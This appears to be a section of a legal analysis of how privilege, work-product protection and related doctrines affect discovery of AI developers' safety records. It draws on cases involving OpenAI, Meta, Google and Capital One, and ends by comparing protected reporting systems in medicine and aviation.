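Even if a plaintiff never sees the government's file, the investigation can make discovery easier. A company that has searched its systems for the FTC has already found and organized many of the documents, so it will struggle to argue that producing them again is too much work. In Apple's case, Davila gave the defendants 14 days to respond to most of the requests he granted, but only five for material they had already collected.

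## Privilege, and whether disclosure leads companies to write less

Even after a judge approves a request for a company's records, the company can withhold privileged ones. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege, because a judge can order the release of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Judges rarely order the release of a lawyer's opinions about a case.

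Attorney-client privilege doesn't protect the facts a client tells a lawyer. Lee (2022), in *In re Grand Jury*, repeated an old example from tax law, in which the figures from a wage form stay unprotected even after a client sends them to a lawyer. Likewise, if OpenAI tested a filter and got a result of 94%, emailing that result to its general counsel wouldn't make it privileged.

### A safety meeting with a lawyer in the room

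Suppose the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) met for an hour on March 12 to discuss the filter that missed its 98% target. For 50 minutes, the members talked about test results while a company lawyer listened. Then someone asked the lawyer whether a launch would violate California's SB 53, and the lawyer answered. OpenAI could probably black out that exchange in the minutes, but it would have to produce the rest.

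OpenAI has already lost a privilege argument in the copyright case brought by authors and newspapers. It withheld Slack messages in which employees and company lawyers discussed deleting data from Library Genesis, a website of pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found no request for legal advice in most of the messages. The lawyers' only contribution was Jason Kwon's renaming of the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear".

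Kwon now oversees both OpenAI's legal department and its investigators. If OpenAI claims privilege over messages to him about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, the plaintiffs can argue that he was helping decide whether to call the police, which isn't legal advice.

A message can also have both a legal and a business purpose. If a SAG member asks the lawyer, "Is 94% enough?", the question could be about safety, the law or both. Federal appeals courts have used different tests to decide whether such messages are privileged.

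Kavanaugh (2014), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.*, took the broader view that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an internal investigation. A defense contractor had investigated claims that it inflated costs and accepted kickbacks in Iraq. A trial judge ordered it to hand over the results because regulations and company policy required the investigation anyway. Kavanaugh reversed that order.

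In *In re Grand Jury*, a company and its law firm withheld documents that mixed tax and legal advice. Lee asked what the primary purpose of each communication was. He saw merit in Kavanaugh's version but didn't decide whether to adopt it, because he thought it would change the result only in close cases. The Supreme Court agreed to review Lee's decision, then dismissed the case in January 2023 without resolving the disagreement, according to JD Supra.

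SB 53 gives developers a new argument under either test. Because the law requires them to follow their own frameworks, they can say that deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is now partly a legal question. Kavanaugh's decision supports this argument, since he protected an investigation that regulations required. But the contractor's legal department ran that investigation, whereas the SAG is a group of company leaders that was reviewing launches before SB 53. Lee also warned that too broad a test would encourage companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

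OpenAI would have a better claim to privilege over questions about what its framework means. Staff might well have asked a lawyer whether the cybersecurity row required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the messages in which they "recently realized" the problem may therefore be privileged, even though they could be among the best evidence of how OpenAI had read the row. A plaintiff could still ask for the safeguard plans that engineers wrote for their own use.

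State law may protect more messages. In federal civil cases, Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally applies state privilege law to claims that arise under state law, as most contract and negligence claims do. California courts look at the main purpose of the client's relationship with the lawyer rather than the purpose of each message, so California law may let a company withhold messages that it would have to produce under Lee's test.

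### Reports the company would have written anyway

A company can't turn an ordinary business report into work product by sending it through a law firm. The bank Capital One tried this after a 2019 data breach. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate breaches. Its law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services and had Mandiant deliver the report to the lawyers.

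Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains why Capital One had to give Mandiant's report to its customers' lawyers. The court asked whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and Capital One couldn't show otherwise. The bank had also shared the report with its regulators, its auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department, and had first paid for it from a budget for "business critical" expenses.

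OpenAI would have even more trouble calling a Safeguards Report work product, because its framework provides for one whether or not anyone is likely to sue. It is less clear whether the investigation of the Hugging Face breach would be protected. OpenAI promised a public technical report, so it needed to find out what happened regardless of any litigation. But if its lawyers commissioned a separate analysis of OpenAI's legal exposure, that analysis would probably be protected. The judge in the Capital One case named separate teams and different scopes of work as ways to protect such material.

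Companies have also asked courts to recognize a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would protect honest internal reviews even if no lawyer took part. Hall (1992), in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.*, refused to apply it to records much like SAG minutes. A ship's officer said he had slipped on oil from a leaking mooring device and injured his back. He wanted the minutes of the ship's safety committee for the year before his fall. The trial judge had withheld most of them, worried that disclosure would discourage frank discussion, and the officer had lost at trial.

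Hall ordered a new trial. She reasoned that companies have strong incentives to review safety even if a plaintiff may later see the results, because they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. The minutes could show whether the company knew about the leak, considered it dangerous and usually fixed hazards quickly.

Her decision leaves developers two arguments for privilege. First, it applies only to voluntary reviews done before an accident, and Hall thought disclosure was more likely to discourage honesty in an investigation afterward. Second, she noted that it may be unfair to make a company give an opponent damaging assessments that the government forced it to write. A developer could make that argument about the risk assessments SB 53 requires. It would be less persuasive for the SAG's reviews, which OpenAI had promised to document before the law took effect. A company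 is even less likely to succeed in California's state courts, because they can't create a privilege that the legislature hasn't enacted.

### Losing privilege by relying on good faith

A company can lose its privilege by using its state of mind as a defense. If an executive testifies, "We honestly believed this was legal," the other side may be entitled to see what the company's lawyers told it. Otherwise, the company could rely on a belief while hiding advice that contradicted it.

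OpenAI's copyright case shows how far a defendant can go before this happens. An employee downloaded books from Library Genesis in 2018, and OpenAI used them in two datasets, Books1 and Books2, to train early GPT models. OpenAI deleted the datasets in 2022, and its lawyers wrote in March 2024 that it had done so "due to their non-use". When the plaintiffs asked for more, OpenAI withdrew the explanation and claimed its reasons were privileged.

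In November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege*, 2025). She thought OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons it claimed were privileged, and had put its good faith in dispute by denying that it infringed copyright willfully. Damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

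District Judge Sidney Stein told OpenAI at a hearing that its shifting position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But he reversed Wang's ruling three weeks later, reasoning in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) that "non-use" was a fact that revealed no legal advice. OpenAI had also denied willfulness without claiming good faith, and it promised not to make that claim at trial. It could still present facts showing it hadn't acted willfully, but testimony that its employees believed their actions were lawful would put the lawyers' advice in issue.

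A developer defending its reading of a safety framework would face the same choice. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI relied partly on its internal experts' judgment that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. An expert's testimony that the model lost track of long tasks would be technical evidence and wouldn't waive privilege. But the experts' notes generally wouldn't be privileged, so a plaintiff could use them to check the testimony.

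Testifying that "we believed we were complying with SB 53" is riskier. Suppose an OpenAI lawyer had warned in January that the critics' reading of the cybersecurity row was stronger. Under Stein's reasoning, the company could keep that warning private while arguing that its own reading was correct, but probably not while arguing that everyone involved sincerely thought the launch was lawful.

A developer that relies on SB 53's good-faith exception for public statements may therefore have to reveal what its lawyers said about the statement. California's state courts are less willing than federal courts to find this kind of waiver, however, and usually do so only if the company relies on the content of the advice itself.

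Talking to the press is less likely to waive privilege. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Williams rejected an argument that Meta waived privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research, because he hadn't revealed any legal advice. OpenAI's statement to a reporter about its experts' judgment should be safe for the same reason. Mentioning an internal investigation in court papers doesn't necessarily waive privilege either. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Appeals Court Decision Protects Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigation* describes a second appeal in which the defense contractor established this.

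### The crime-fraud exception and Meta's research

Privilege also doesn't cover communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Wang refused to apply this exception to OpenAI's messages about deleting the datasets because the alleged crime, downloading the books, was already over. Hixson (2025), a magistrate judge in a copyright case against Meta, rejected a similar argument about a document Meta had created after the alleged crime.

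Legal advice to a developer on how to respond to a lawsuit over an unsafe launch would therefore normally stay privileged, but advice on how to write a system card that the developer knew was false might not.

The most disputed recent ruling on the exception concerns Meta's research on teenagers. In October 2025, Williams, a judge in the District of Columbia's local court, reviewed four sets of messages in which Meta researchers described to each other lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work on risks to teenagers. Meta was already facing lawsuits over those risks. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, and she ordered the company to produce the messages. She stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct.

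Meta responded that it hadn't deleted or destroyed any research findings, Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider and accused the company of "sleight of hand", according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026).

That same month, two California courts looked at the same four documents and found that the exception did not apply, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) pointed out. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers may give privileged advice about the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

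The federal ruling depended on what had happened to the earlier drafts. Berman (2026) explained in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that two of the four documents concerned possible changes to a study proposal, none of which Meta made. The third was about redesigning the study, and the fourth was about a slide deck that did change. Meta confirmed that it still had the earlier versions. The judge let Meta withhold the lawyers' advice but ordered it to produce the versions from before and after, so the plaintiffs could see every change. In May, he again rejected the exception and ordered Meta to produce more versions of the slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

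Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's orders, but the court refused in July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quoted the court as saying that Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. That standard is very demanding, so the decision doesn't show that the appeal judges would have ruled as Williams did.

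In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took another approach in four states' trial against Meta. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which isn't privileged. She added that a witness may be able to describe the original report's contents even if a lawyer's instruction to change it is privileged.

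Her approach suits a dispute over a safety framework. Suppose an engineer's draft for the SAG reads, "These safeguards do not sufficiently minimize the risk," and the final version reads, "These safeguards could be stronger." A lawyer's message suggesting the change might be privileged, but the two versions would show how OpenAI's description of the safeguards changed. A plaintiff should therefore ask for version histories. OpenAI could object if the engineer wrote the first draft only to get legal advice, but not if the draft was for the SAG.

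### The objection that disclosure punishes candor

Suppose two developers launch equally risky models. One developer's safety group writes four pages of minutes that include every member's doubts, while the other's writes only "Safeguards sufficient. Approved." If both are sued, the careful developer has given the plaintiff more to quote, so its staff may decide to raise their doubts by phone next time instead of in writing.

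The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which represent businesses, argued in their brief for Meta that lawyers routinely correct imprecise language, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. Both groups have an obvious interest in a broad privilege, but the point is fair, since an engineer who writes "this is negligent" may only mean "I wouldn't have done it this way."

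The best evidence that companies respond to lawsuits by changing what they write comes from Google. In a case over its app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had a duty to preserve evidence but let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours by default and let employees choose which ones to save. He concluded that Google intended to keep the chats out of litigation. When Epic Games took its claims to trial, he told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

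In the government's 2024 case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta described how Google had trained employees to "communicate with care" and to copy lawyers on sensitive emails, including some that didn't need legal advice. Google initially withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then produced them after a second review. Mehta thought Google had learned from earlier antitrust cases in which companies' own messages hurt them. In a 2025 case over online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema also criticized Google's misuse of privilege. Neither judge penalized Google for these practices.

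Google's conduct supports the objection, but it concerned business strategy, not safety testing. Meta's research on possible harms is a closer comparison. Meta's lawyers suggested changes to that research while the company faced lawsuits over those harms, so litigation may affect how a company studies its own products. The four documents don't show how often this happened or whether Meta did less research as a result.

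Hall's reasoning in the cruise ship case doesn't fully answer the objection either. She was probably right that companies will keep reviewing safety, but they can hold the same meetings and write shorter minutes. OpenAI can't stop testing its models without giving up most of its framework, but it would lose very little by recording only that "SAG discussed the results".

The record-keeping duties in SB 53 and, for developers that sign it, the European Union's code limit how little a company can write. A company couldn't meet all of them with one-line records. But it can give formal reasons for a launch without recording who disagreed, so the duties do more to preserve official explanations than candid discussion.

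Missing records can also hurt the company. The rules on preserving evidence don't apply to notes that nobody wrote, but Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence can let a party use a gap in regularly kept records to show that something didn't happen. If the SAG recorded a discussion of filter results for five launches but not for the sixth, a jury could infer that it didn't discuss the sixth launch's results. A party can argue this only if the company had kept good records before, so the argument wouldn't work against a developer whose minutes were always one line long.

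Detailed records are most valuable to a company that made a reasonable decision. Minutes that record a dissent and the group's answer to it may help even more than minutes that only give reasons, since they show that the group considered the problem. A company that expects to make defensible decisions therefore has a good reason to keep writing things down, though this won't reassure an employee who worries about one blunt sentence being read aloud in court.

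### Protected reporting in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation both protect some reports so that people will keep writing them, but they protect different things. A 2005 federal law lets US hospitals analyze medical errors and send the results to approved patient safety organizations. Injured patients can still get their medical records, but in most lawsuits they can't use the hospital's own analysis of what went wrong. Hall traced an older form of this protection, the privilege for self-critical analysis, to a 1970 malpractice case in which a court protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings.

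In US aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If a person reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine them or suspend their license, though it can still find that they broke the rules. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Because the shared reports are anonymous, investigators can't easily ask whoever wrote them for more details.

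The medical approach would be a bad fit for disputes over what a safety framework means. Plaintiffs would get the test scores but not the SAG's analysis, which could show why the company considered 94% sufficient. An aviation-style system would let an engineer report a missed target to a regulator without fear of punishment, and plaintiffs could still get the SAG's file through discovery. But SAG members would know their file was discoverable, so the system wouldn't make their minutes any more candid.

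A legislature could instead protect a developer's post-incident analysis and leave its pre-launch reviews open to discovery, much as Hall distinguished the two. Hugging Face might then lose access to OpenAI's frankest account of the breach, but it could still find out what OpenAI had considered safe enough beforehand.
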